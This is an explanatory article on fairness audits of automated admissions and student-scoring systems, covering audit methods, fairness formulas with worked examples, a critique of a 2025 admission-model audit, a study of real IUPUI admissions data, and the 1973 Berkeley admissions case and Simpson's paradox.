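# Fairness audits of automated decisions in education and admissions: what they measure and where they mislead

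## What an audit of an admissions or student-scoring system measures

A fairness audit is a structured check of whether a decision system treats groups of people differently. Universities, colleges and education agencies run many such systems. Some are statistical models trained on past records, and others are fixed rules that a clerk could apply by hand. The auditor chooses a trait, such as gender, race or whether a student's parents attended university, and compares the system's decisions across the resulting groups. This trait is called the protected attribute, whether or not a law protects it.

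Fairness audits began with paper tests. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, critics asked whether the tests colleges and employers used to select people discriminated on grounds the Act prohibited. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) shows that between 1966 and 1976, researchers in educational and employment testing defined several of the fairness criteria that computer scientists proposed again in the 2010s. Audits of admissions models today largely use tools that psychologists developed for admissions tests.

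Audits cover several kinds of decisions. Some systems rank applicants. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a selective college whose admissions office wanted new algorithmic scores because its earlier tool relied heavily on standardized tests, which applicants no longer had to submit. Staff still reviewed every application. Other systems score essays or predict which students are at risk, and *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) reviews education research that includes both tasks. An outside vendor may control the model that flags students, as in the early warning systems that *Fairness Theatre* (2026) studies. Agencies also use formulas to award grades and to select people for checks, for instance on whether a student is entitled to a grant.

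A high selection rate benefits a group in admissions but harms it when an agency is choosing which students to investigate for fraud, so the auditor has to decide at the outset which decision counts as favorable.

### Five ways to audit, and the data each one needs

The simplest audit compares outcomes, using counts of how many people in each group applied and how many the system selected. Group tables of this kind can support a legal case. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only group tables of decisions and true outcomes when it examined a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

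Raw outcomes don't show why the rates differ, so auditors usually run a regression next. They fit an equation that predicts the decision from group membership, grades, test scores and other variables. The coefficient on group membership is the adjusted gap, the difference that remains between people who are alike on the chosen variables. This method requires individual records, ideally with everything the decision-makers saw.

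Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain how such a regression can overstate or understate discrimination. Suppose reference letters counted in the decision and differ on average by group, but the records lack them. The adjusted gap can then suggest discrimination where there is none. If the auditor instead adjusts for a variable that is only a proxy for group membership, the gap shrinks and hides real discrimination. They propose adjusting only for the estimated chance of the outcome that the decision-maker cares about. For a college, that would mean comparing admission rates among applicants with the same estimated chance of completing the degree. In data on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, Jung and colleagues found much larger racial disparities in weapon searches with this method than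 with a regression that adjusted for every recorded variable.

A third kind of audit compares predictions with later results. The auditor checks whether students with the same entry score went on to do equally well in each group. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service did this in the 1960s with SAT scores and college grades at three state-supported institutions. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, she pieced together students' race from an admissions office, a list from the NAACP (the civil rights organization) and class pictures. She found little evidence that the SAT was a biased predictor. Later, larger studies found that the test predicted higher grades for black students than they earned. An audit like Cleary's needs scores, the protected attribute and results that may take years to arrive. Those results exist only for people who were admitted, a problem statisticians call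 selective labels.

An auditor who can read the system's code, or the weights a model gives to its inputs, can see which variables the system uses and how it turns them into an output. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) notes that this approach requires full access to the source code, and that even the more transparent online platforms keep parts of theirs closed. In research on platform algorithms, the vast majority of audits infer behavior from outputs instead, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). A fixed admissions formula may fit on one page, and reading it shows whether gender is an input. To find out whether the formula lowers women's admission rate, the auditor also needs applicant data, because the effect depends on who applies.

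A correspondence test is an experiment in which the auditor submits the same application more than once, changes only the signals of group membership, such as a first name, and compares the decisions. The auditor needs no applicant records, only a way to submit applications to the system or the committee. The method comes from audit studies in social science, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses its counterpart for algorithms, in which the auditor can query a model but cannot look inside it. Known weaknesses of the algorithmic version include a poor overall picture of how the system behaves, no way to study its components separately, and misleading results when the queries are too simple. In admissions, the test also holds the rest of the file constant, so it cannot detect a disadvantage that arises because girls and boys apply with different subjects or references.

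### The measures and their formulas

Write D = 1 when the system admits an applicant, and Y = 1 when the applicant is qualified, in the sense that he or she would complete the degree. P(D = 1 | A) is then the admission rate of group A, and P(Y = 1 | A) is its base rate, the share of the group that is qualified. The rate gap, which the machine-learning literature calls the demographic parity difference, is a subtraction:

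rate gap = P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B)

The four-fifths ratio divides the same two numbers, with the higher rate underneath:

four-fifths ratio = lower admission rate ÷ higher admission rate

An audit flags a ratio below 0.8. This cutoff comes from US employment law and has been in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC, 2024) guidelines on employee selection since 1978. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers or if a recruiting program has made the applicant pool unusual.

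The ratio and the gap can give conflicting results. Rates of 7% and 5% differ by 2 points but have a ratio of 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule, while rates of 70% and 60% differ by 10 points and pass at 0.86. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) acknowledges the rule's intuitive appeal but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use.

The ratio's legal basis has weakened in 2026. In June the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact, meaning liability for unequal effects without proof of intent, violate the Constitution. The National Law Review reported that the commission planned to rescind parts of the selection guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Schools are instead covered by Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, color and national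 origin in federally funded programs. The U.S. Department of Education removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in July. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, add that the department's civil rights office will pursue only claims of intentional discrimination, while state civil rights laws remain in force. A racial gap in admission rates therefore no longer establishes a violation of the department's rules by itself, though auditors can still report the ratio as a convention of measurement.

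Neither the gap nor the ratio takes account of who was qualified. Error rates do:

true positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y = 1)

false positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y = 0)

The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the system admits, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it admits. Equalized odds, a condition that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, put forward under that name, holds when both rates are the same in each group:

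P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Hardt and colleagues also proposed a looser version, equal opportunity, that requires only equal true positive rates. Nancy Cole had suggested that criterion for tests in 1973.

Calibration concerns the score S that a system gives, before anyone turns it into a decision. It requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group:

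P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s

Calibration requires that if 60% of the men who score 70 complete the degree, 60% of the women who score 70 do too. Calibration alone doesn't prevent discrimination. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a bank that scores borrowers only by neighborhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If black and white borrowers default at similar rates within each neighborhood, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas.

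### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, and half of A and 40% of B are qualified. In both groups, a model admits 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 400 |
| Qualified and admitted | 400 | 320 |
| Unqualified and admitted | 50 | 60 |
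| All admitted | 450 | 380 |
| Admission rate | 45% | 38% |
| Qualified share of those admitted | 89% | 84% |

The two groups' selection rates differ by 7 percentage points. The ratio of the rates is 0.84, so the model passes the four-fifths rule. The model also satisfies equalized odds exactly, meaning its true positive and false positive rates are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the difference in base rates.

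The bottom row would lead some auditors to the opposite complaint. The economist Gary Becker proposed judging decisions by their outcomes. If the people admitted from one group succeed more often, the college has presumably demanded more of them. By that test, the model is harder on group A, although its admission rate is higher. Jung and colleagues use a lending example to show why this inference is unreliable. In it, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank that lends to everyone above 90% applies the same standard to both groups, yet its black borrowers repay more often, so Becker's test would wrongly indicate a double standard.

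Could a better model satisfy every criterion at once? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation for criminal risk scores that applies equally to admissions. With p for the base rate, FPR and TPR for the false and true positive rates, and PPV for the qualified share of those admitted, it reads:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The right-hand side is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 for group A and 0.667 × 0.1875 × 0.8 for group B, which both equal 10%. Now suppose the college requires that 89% of those admitted from B be qualified, as in A. Calibration would require this of a score with only two values, admit and reject. If the true positive rate stays at 80%, the false positive rate for B must fall to 6.7%, so equalized odds fails. The model then admits 40 unqualified applicants from B instead of 60, and B's admission rate drops to 36%, which widens the gap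 in admission rates to 9 points.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if both groups have the same base rate (the share who are qualified) or the score predicts every case correctly. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. Meeting the conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The theorem also applies to scores given by an admissions committee.

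The choice of which fairness criterion to relax depends on values, as *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (2025) says of university admissions. Testing researchers faced the same choice in the 1970s, but Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the researchers' work on fairness formulas largely stopped by the end of that decade, without agreement on when to prefer one criterion to another.

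Equal admission rates can be more misleading than unequal ones. Suppose group A is unchanged, but 600 of group B's 1,000 applicants are qualified, and the model admits 70% of B's qualified applicants and 7.5% of its unqualified ones. It then admits 420 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants from B, which is 45% of the group. Group A's rate is also 45%, so the gap is zero, the ratio is 1, and an auditor who compared only admission rates would pass the model. Yet it rejects 30% of the qualified applicants from B, compared with 20% of those from A.

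Opposite biases can also cancel out. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes a hypothetical college that admits 32% of men and 32% of women overall, even though one department strongly favors men and the other strongly favors women.

All these figures are calculated as if the rates were known exactly, but real audits estimate them from samples. With 100 applicants in each group, the usual 95% margin of error around a 7-point gap is about 14 points either way, so an auditor of a small course could not tell the gap from zero. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, with a true gap of 7 points. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the gap in the wrong direction, as did 25% of samples of 500. They also found that an auditor can reach the wrong conclusion by querying a model with records that lack one important variable.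 Group tables remained reliable in their simulations, even with random noise added to protect privacy, provided the samples were not small.

### Confounders, mediators and proxies

A gap in rates between groups can have many causes, and the auditor makes assumptions about them when choosing which variables to adjust for. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) divides the other variables into confounders, which the protected attribute does not influence, and mediators, which it may influence.

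Age can confound a comparison between applicants whose parents have degrees and applicants whose parents do not, because older applicants grew up when fewer parents had degrees. Suppose a college admits 50% of school leavers but only 30% of older applicants, regardless of their parents' education. If school leavers make up 90% of the group with graduate parents and 60% of the other group, the admission rates are 48% and 42%. Comparing applicants of the same age removes the gap, which is correct if the audit is meant to measure how parental education affects an applicant's chances. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives the general principle that adjusting for confounders blocks the non-causal paths between the attribute and the decision.

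A mediator is a variable through which group membership affects the decision. Suppose the college admits 60% of applicants who took advanced mathematics and 20% of those who did not. Graduate parents steer their children towards the course, so 70% of applicants with graduate parents took it, compared with 40% of other applicants. The admission rates are then 48% and 36%. Adjusting for the course again reduces the gap to zero, but this time the adjustment removes part of the effect of parental education. Department choice is a mediator between sex and the decision in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025).

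The arithmetic of the two cases is identical. Only knowledge of what causes what separates them, and an admissions database does not contain it.

Whether to adjust for a mediator depends on the audit's question. Jung and colleagues recall *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 Supreme Court case on an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule shut out many black employees and had little relation to job performance. A regression that adjusted for the diploma would have shrunk the racial gap and hidden the effect of the disputed rule. Similarly, an auditor should not adjust for mathematics when asking whether the college's mathematics requirement is justified, but should adjust for it when taking the requirement as given and asking whether staff apply it evenly.

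A proxy variable carries information about a protected attribute without stating it directly. For example, a college may delete gender from its records but keep the name of each applicant's secondary school. If the school is single-sex, its name reveals the applicant's gender, and a model trained on biased past decisions can give lower scores to applicants from girls' schools. Hardt and colleagues call such variables redundant encodings, and because of them consider ignoring the protected attribute an ineffective safeguard.

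The same variable can be classified in more than one way. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives zip code as an example of a confounder. Jung and colleagues observe that, where neighborhoods are segregated, one could exclude zip code as a proxy for race or include it as legitimate information. Readers can learn very little from an adjusted gap unless the auditor defends choices of this kind.

### Who counts as qualified

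True and false positive rates, equalized odds and calibration all depend on the outcome Y, which a college rarely observes. Writing about employment tests in 1966, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as unequal chances of being hired among people with equal probabilities of success. Hutchinson and Mitchell explain that he also recognized that an employer can see who succeeds after selection, but can't see anyone's probability of success when choosing. A college has the same problem when it chooses applicants.

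Auditors use a label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the quality of interest. The label could be a past admission decision, but a model that predicts those decisions perfectly only reproduces the judgments of earlier selectors. First-year grades and degree completion are better labels, but they also depend on how teachers grade and on which students run out of money. Label bias is a systematic difference, by group, between the label and the quality it stands for. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of arrests, since police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses. They see no easy solution, because arrests and convictions are typically the only outcomes recorded.

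A small amount of label bias is enough to change the result of the worked example. In the table, 600 people in group B are recorded as unqualified. If 100 of them would actually have done well, and the model admitted 10 of those 100, the same share as of the rest, then group B has 500 qualified applicants, as many as group A, and the model admitted 330 of them. The true positive rate is then 66% for B, against 80% for A. The counts in the auditor's file are unchanged, so an auditor using them would still find that equalized odds holds.

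## A 2025 admission model checked by gender and parental education

The label is also the main difficulty in a recent audit of an admissions model. In *LLM-Augmented and Fair Machine Learning Framework for University Admission Prediction*, Abbadi, Himeur and colleagues (2025) trained five models on about 2,350 student records to predict who gets into university. The best model, which combines the other four, was right 91% of the time. Their audit found predicted admission rates of 67% for men and 76% for women, and of 78% for students in the high parental education group and 67% for those in the low group. They call these gaps moderate and recommend continued monitoring. Both pairs of rates pass the four-fifths rule, with ratios of 0.88 and 0.86.

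The records come from four separate files, which cover different students at different stages of education:

| File | Records | Listed contents |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate admissions | 400 | Scores on the GRE (a graduate entrance test) and TOEFL (an English test), college grades, ratings of statements and letters, research experience |
| High school performance | 1,000 | Math, reading and writing scores, demographics |
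| Secondary school grades | 650 | Grades, parental support, absences |
| Undergraduate admissions | 300 | Grades, SAT scores, extracurricular activities |

None of the four datasets lists both demographics and an admission decision. The graduate file's admission column holds a probability between 0 and 1, which Abbadi and colleagues converted to a label using a cutoff of 0.5. A public file of the same kind, the *Graduate Admissions Prediction Dataset*, has no column for gender or parental education. The 1,000-student school file has demographics, and its stated uses include the fairness audit, but its other listed contents are exam scores. For the audit, Abbadi and colleagues averaged the three scores into a "Performance" score, but they do not explain how that score becomes an admission decision.

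### What the gap can mean

Abbadi and colleagues do not state which records, or which of the five models, produced the audited rates. The school file is the most likely source, because it has the demographics and they built the Performance score for this purpose. This is an inference, as are any conclusions based on it.

The simplest possibility is that "admitted" means scoring above a chosen pass mark on the Performance score. In that case, the label would not record any university's decisions. The gap would show that more women than men did well in school exams, and a model trained on the label would roughly reproduce it.

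The reported rates are consistent with this reading. A teaching dataset that circulates online also has 1,000 students, with columns for gender, parental education and scores in math, reading and writing. A copy analyzed in *project StudentsPerfomance* contains 482 men and 518 women, and 715 of these students average 60 or more. Admission rates of 67% for men and 76% for women would select about 717. Other data and other pass marks could give the same total, so the similarity does not establish that Abbadi and colleagues used this file.

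The teaching dataset may also be synthetic. RDocumentation's *exam_data* describes a 1,000-row version as synthetic, while OpenML describes another copy only as marks that students secured. The portfolio project *student success exams* uses similar fictional scores from a generator that Royce Kimmons hosts for data science students. If the audited file came from such a generator, the gender gap would come from the program that produced the scores.

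Averaging the three subjects may also have determined which gender came out ahead. In the teaching dataset, men score 5.1 points higher than women in math, but reading and writing scores, which are almost interchangeable (their correlation is 0.95), make up two thirds of the average. An audit of the same students on math alone, which an engineering faculty might use, would probably find a gap in favor of men. The pass mark also matters, and *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) examined how the grade threshold affects fairness measures on five educational datasets.

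Alternatively, a model trained on the merged records may have predicted admission for the school students, who had no GRE scores or college grades, the strongest predictors. The published procedure merges the files first, then drops any column with more than 30% of its values missing and fills the remaining blanks with the mean or the most common value. As written, this would drop GRE scores, which 83% of the merged records lack. GRE scores still appear among the top predictors, so either the actual steps must have differed or that part of the analysis used only the graduate file.

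The rule for blanks could have affected gender even more. The 650-record file resembles a Portuguese school dataset of 649 students that, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), records sex and each parent's education. If both school files record gender, 700 of the 2,350 merged records (29.8%) lack it. This is just under the limit, so the procedure would keep the column and assign the most common gender to all 700 graduate and undergraduate applicants. Differences between men and women in the results would then partly reflect differences between the files.

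None of these routes would show how a university treats men and women. Abbadi and colleagues describe their framework as deployable, but a university would have to repeat the audit on its own applicants before adopting it.

### Missing error rates and deleted records

Abbadi and colleagues name equalized odds as a criterion and define a single number for it, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates:

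equalized odds gap = ½ × (|TPR for A − TPR for B| + |FPR for A − FPR for B|)

They report no value for the equalized odds gap, and it cannot be calculated from the admission rates. Suppose 67% of men and 80% of women are qualified, and the model admits 90% of qualified and 20% of unqualified students of either gender. It then admits 67% of men and 76% of women, as reported, and the gap is zero. Now suppose 80% of both groups are qualified, and the model still admits 90% of qualified and 20% of unqualified women, but only 80% of qualified and 15% of unqualified men. The admission rates are again 67% and 76%, but the gap is 7.5 points.

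An auditor needs a recorded outcome for each student to tell these cases apart. One school dataset in *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for fairness methods, records whether each student succeeded in their education and whether people who saw some of the student's details expected them to succeed. The dataset also includes sex and parental education, so an auditor can measure how much these expectations differ from the actual results in each group.

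During data cleaning, Abbadi and colleagues deleted 39 of the 400 graduate records because the label did not fit the applicant's profile. Some applicants had GRE scores of at least 320 and a grade average above 9.5 on a ten-point scale but were labeled as not admitted. Others had weaker profiles but were labeled as admitted. Such records may be typing errors, but in a file of real decisions they may also be the clearest evidence of discrimination.

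Suppose a college admits 95 of 100 strong male applicants and 80 of 100 strong female applicants. Deleting the records of strong applicants marked as rejected would remove 5 men and 20 women. All the remaining applicants were admitted, so the 15-point gap would disappear. An auditor should instead check such records against the original applications and report the results with and without any that remain unexplained.

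The graduate file lists no gender, so nobody can check whether the 39 deletions fell more heavily on one gender. The file's labels also come from a probability, so some of the deleted records may reflect odd estimates rather than anyone's decision. Abbadi and colleagues write that cleaning improved fairness as well as accuracy, but they give no group rates from before the deletion.

The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret. The accuracy of logistic regression, the simplest of the five models, rose from 85.0% to 89.5%. If these figures refer to the graduate file, the model made about 60 errors on the original 400 records and 38 on the 361 that remained after 39 were deleted. If 22 of the original errors were on the deleted records, deleting those records would explain the whole improvement.

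### How precise is a 9-point gap?

The audit gives neither group sizes nor margins of error. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) observes that earlier work often leaves out the uncertainty. The usual 95% interval for a rate gap, which *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) calls the Wald interval, needs only the two rates and the two group sizes:

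gap ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the admission rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With 500 men and 500 women, the interval around the 9-point gap runs from 3.4 to 14.6 points. With 100 of each, it runs from −3.5 to 21.5 points, so the data would be compatible with no gap or a small one in favor of men.

Both group sizes are plausible. The whole school file would supply about 500 students of each gender. Abbadi and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data for testing, which for the school file would be about 100 of each. By the standard formula, an auditor needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

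Smaller groups need other methods. Auditors often use the bootstrap, which draws repeated samples from the data to estimate how much a result varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable when samples are extremely small. Comparing many groups at once also distorts results. Even if six groups have the same true admission rate, the highest observed rate will exceed the lowest in almost any sample. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of differences between groups are statistically biased in this way, and that ordinary bootstrap intervals can have the same error.

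### An audit of real admissions records

Van Busum and Fang (2024) used actual decisions in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*. Their data cover about 19,500 applicants to the School of Science at IUPUI, a large urban university in Indianapolis, from fall 2017 to spring 2023. The records include each applicant's gender, race and first-generation status (whether the applicant was the first in the family to attend college). The outcome is direct admission to the school, so applicants whom the university admitted without a place in the school count as rejected.

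The school changed its admission rule partway through this period. At first it required a high school grade average of at least 3.0 and a test score of at least 1080 on the SAT scale. From spring 2021, applicants could withhold their scores, and those who did needed an average of 3.3 and sufficient preparation in math. Van Busum and Fang trained one model on about 11,600 applicants under the old rule, another on about 7,900 under the new one, and a third on all applicants without using their test scores.

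The researchers compared the groups on accuracy, sensitivity (the true positive rate) and specificity (one minus the false positive rate), and counted any difference above 5 points as a bias. They trained each model on a random two thirds of its data and repeated the procedure up to 500 times with new splits. The table gives the average errors of the model that covers all applicants without test scores.

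| Group | Admitted by the school, rejected by the model | Rejected by the school, admitted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.2% | 28.9% |
| Women | 11.7% | 34.5% |
| First-generation | 19.4% | 29.0% |
| Not first-generation | 9.5% | 34.2% |
| Non-white | 16.5% | 28.4% |
| White | 8.5% | 37.4% |

The model wrongly rejects first-generation students twice as often as others. The gap is much smaller in overall accuracy, which on a single split was 77% for first-generation students and 82% for the rest, just under the study's 5-point threshold for bias. The gender difference in specificity was 3.2 points on that split, also below the threshold, but it averaged 5.6 points over 500 splits, which is above it. Because every split reuses the same applicants, repetition removes the effect of how the data happened to be divided but not the sampling error in the data as a whole.

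Van Busum and Fang do not report admission rates by group, but one can estimate the rates from their figures. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of applicants the school admitted and rejected, so one can solve for those shares. On the single split, the school had admitted about 52% of first-generation applicants and 65% of others. The model would admit about 55% of first-generation applicants and 71% of others, which widens the gap from 13 to 16 points. The school had admitted about 62% of both men and women.

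The model trained on these decisions may have made the gap larger because it used first-generation status as a proxy for the missing test scores, though the study does not test this. The school's rule did not mention first-generation status, but the model had it as an input, and only grades and gender mattered more to its predictions. First-generation students made up 18% of those who met the old thresholds and 24% of those who met the new ones, which suggests that test scores had kept many of them from qualifying. A model without the scores can rate first-generation applicants lower as a group, including those who scored well. It would then wrongly reject more of them and wrongly admit fewer, as the table shows.

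Van Busum and Fang also calculated three fairness metrics, and only two of the differences exceeded 5 points. They attribute this to the models' high accuracy, but their definitions of the metrics may also contribute. Two of the metrics compare average predicted probabilities among students grouped by the model's predicted outcome, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions group people by their true outcome. A first-generation student whom the model wrongly rejects is therefore left out of the average for students predicted to be admitted, so the metric can miss the error.

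Van Busum and Fang acknowledge the study's limits. The 5-point threshold is partly subjective, the data come from one school, and the records under the new rule cover only two and a half years, which overlap with the pandemic. Removing test scores from old applications does not show who would apply under a test-optional policy. The models also ignore scores that some students chose to submit under the new rule. Most importantly, the researchers treat the school's decisions as correct, so the models' errors cannot show whether its admissions policy was fair. The data are not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis.

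### Where to draw the line on parental education

Colleges seldom openly select applicants on parental education, but auditors use it because it is usually a rough proxy for circumstances that records leave out, such as family income, help with schoolwork and knowledge of how to apply. In the teaching dataset, it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in students' average scores, even though mean scores at the highest- and lowest-scoring levels of parental education differ by 10.5 points.

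Datasets also record parental education in different ways. *Analyzing exam scores*, which uses data with the same columns as the teaching dataset, defines it as the highest level either parent reached. The Portuguese school dataset rates the mother and father separately from 0 to 4. Van Busum and Fang ask whether anyone in the family attended college before the student. A student whose father left college without a degree and whose mother never went is not first-generation by that definition, but she would be under one based on whether a parent had graduated.

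Abbadi and colleagues do not say how they divided "high" from "low" parental education. The table shows the estimated effect of different dividing lines in the teaching dataset if a student needed an average of 60 to be admitted. The estimates assume that scores at each of the six education levels follow a normal curve. The estimated overall admission rate is 71%, close to the actual share of 71.5%.

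| Minimum parental education for the high group | Students in high and low groups | Estimated admission rates | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | 821 and 179 | 72% and 63% | 9 |
| Some college | 625 and 375 | 77% and 61% | 15 |
| Associate's degree (two years) | 399 and 601 | 78% and 66% | 13 |
| Bachelor's degree | 177 and 823 | 82% and 68% | 13 |
| Master's degree | 59 and 941 | 84% and 70% | 14 |

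(The gaps are rounded after subtraction.)

The gap ranges from 9 to 15 points, although the students and the pass mark are the same in every row. Drawing the line between groups at the associate's degree comes closest to the 78% and 67% that Abbadi and colleagues report. Drawing it at some college, the nearest match to Van Busum and Fang's definition of first-generation status, produces the widest gap. The choice of line also changes the group sizes, which affect the margin of error. If the 11-point gap in the 2025 audit came from groups of 399 and 601 students, its margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way, but with groups of 59 and 941 it would be 11 points, as large as the gap.

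## Berkeley 1973: a gap that shrank within departments

Splitting applicants by a second variable can change a gap far more than moving the line between two groups. The best-known example comes from *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975), which examined 12,763 applications to the 101 graduate departments of the University of California, Berkeley, for fall 1973. The departments admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.78, which would fail the four-fifths rule. If Berkeley had admitted women at its overall rate of 41%, it would have admitted 277 more, a shortfall far too large to explain by chance.

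Faculty in each department largely decided whom to admit, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the shortfall of women. They set aside 16 departments that had no women applicants or had turned nobody away. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, but their combined shortfall was only 26 women, compared with 277 across the university. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

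Where people applied explains the gap. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women tended to admit a smaller share of all their applicants. Bickel and colleagues multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who applied there and added up the results. This gave an expected total of about 1,434 women admitted, and Berkeley admitted 60 more. Department choice thus accounts for a shortfall of about 337 women, and decisions within departments offset 60 of it.

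"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" concluded that the campus as a whole had not discriminated against women. The same calculation for 1969 to 1972 showed that the number of women admitted each year ranged from 4 fewer to 25 more than expected, differences small enough to be due to chance.

### The arithmetic in six departments

The 1975 article does not list admission rates by department. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (1998), an extract from Freedman, Pisani and Purves's statistics textbook, lists the rates for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

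| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Each sex's overall rate is an average of its six departmental rates, weighted by where its members applied:

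men: (825 × 62% + 560 × 63% + 325 × 37% + 417 × 33% + 191 × 28% + 373 × 6%) ÷ 2,691 = 44.5%

women: (108 × 82% + 25 × 68% + 593 × 34% + 375 × 35% + 393 × 24% + 341 × 7%) ÷ 1,835 = 30.3%

Just over half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants.

Freedman and colleagues then give both sexes the same application pattern, weighting every department by its total number of applicants:

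men: (933 × 62% + 585 × 63% + 918 × 37% + 792 × 33% + 584 × 28% + 714 × 6%) ÷ 4,526 = 39%

women: (933 × 82% + 585 × 68% + 918 × 34% + 792 × 35% + 584 × 24% + 714 × 7%) ÷ 4,526 = 43%

A 14-point gap in favor of men has become a 4-point gap in favor of women. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses when the data are split into subgroups.

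The reversal at Berkeley is less complete than its reputation suggests. Men had the higher admission rate in departments C and E, and women's 4-point advantage in the adjusted rates comes entirely from department A. Without A, the raw rates are 37% for men and 27% for women, and adjusting for department brings both to 33%, which removes the gap but does not reverse it.

### What the authors assumed

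Bickel and colleagues use "bias" to mean an association between sex and decision that is too strong to be chance, and "discrimination" to mean that an applicant's sex influenced the decision when sex had nothing to do with qualifications. Inferring discrimination from bias required two assumptions.

One assumption was that the ratio of men to women applying to a field is unrelated to anything else that affects admission. The departmental figures show that this is false, and the estimate that 1,434 women would be admitted no longer relies on it.

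Bickel and colleagues kept their other assumption, that men and women applying to the same field are equally qualified. They acknowledged that grades and test scores could in theory be used to check it, but cited "enormous practical difficulties". They also conceded that it was false in its broadest form, since women had less preparation in mathematics, which many graduate fields required.

The comparison within departments depends heavily on this assumption. Department A admitted 62% of its male applicants and 82% of its female applicants, but it could still have discriminated against women. Its rates would have been the same if 62% of the men and 91% of the women were strong candidates, and it admitted every strong man, nine in ten strong women, and no one else. Applicants could differ in this way if women applied to a mostly male field only when they were unusually well prepared.

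Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, adjusted for differences between applicants and found no evidence in four of the cases they examined that sex itself played a role. Where one sex had an advantage, it was the sex with fewer applicants to that program. The six Berkeley departments fit the same pattern, although only in department A is the difference clearly larger than chance would produce. Bickel and colleagues thought most committees that favored women were trying to correct long-standing shortages of women in their fields. Without data on qualifications, an auditor can't tell whether a department admitted women at a higher rate because of such a policy or because the women who applied were stronger candidates.

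### Kruskal's objection

After the article appeared, the statistician William Kruskal of the University of Chicago wrote to Bickel that the split by department did not clear Berkeley of discrimination. Kruskal invented a university whose two departments both discriminate openly but produce the same figures as an example that Bickel and colleagues had used to illustrate fair treatment. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) retell the exchange in *Mediation*, a chapter of *The Book of Why*.

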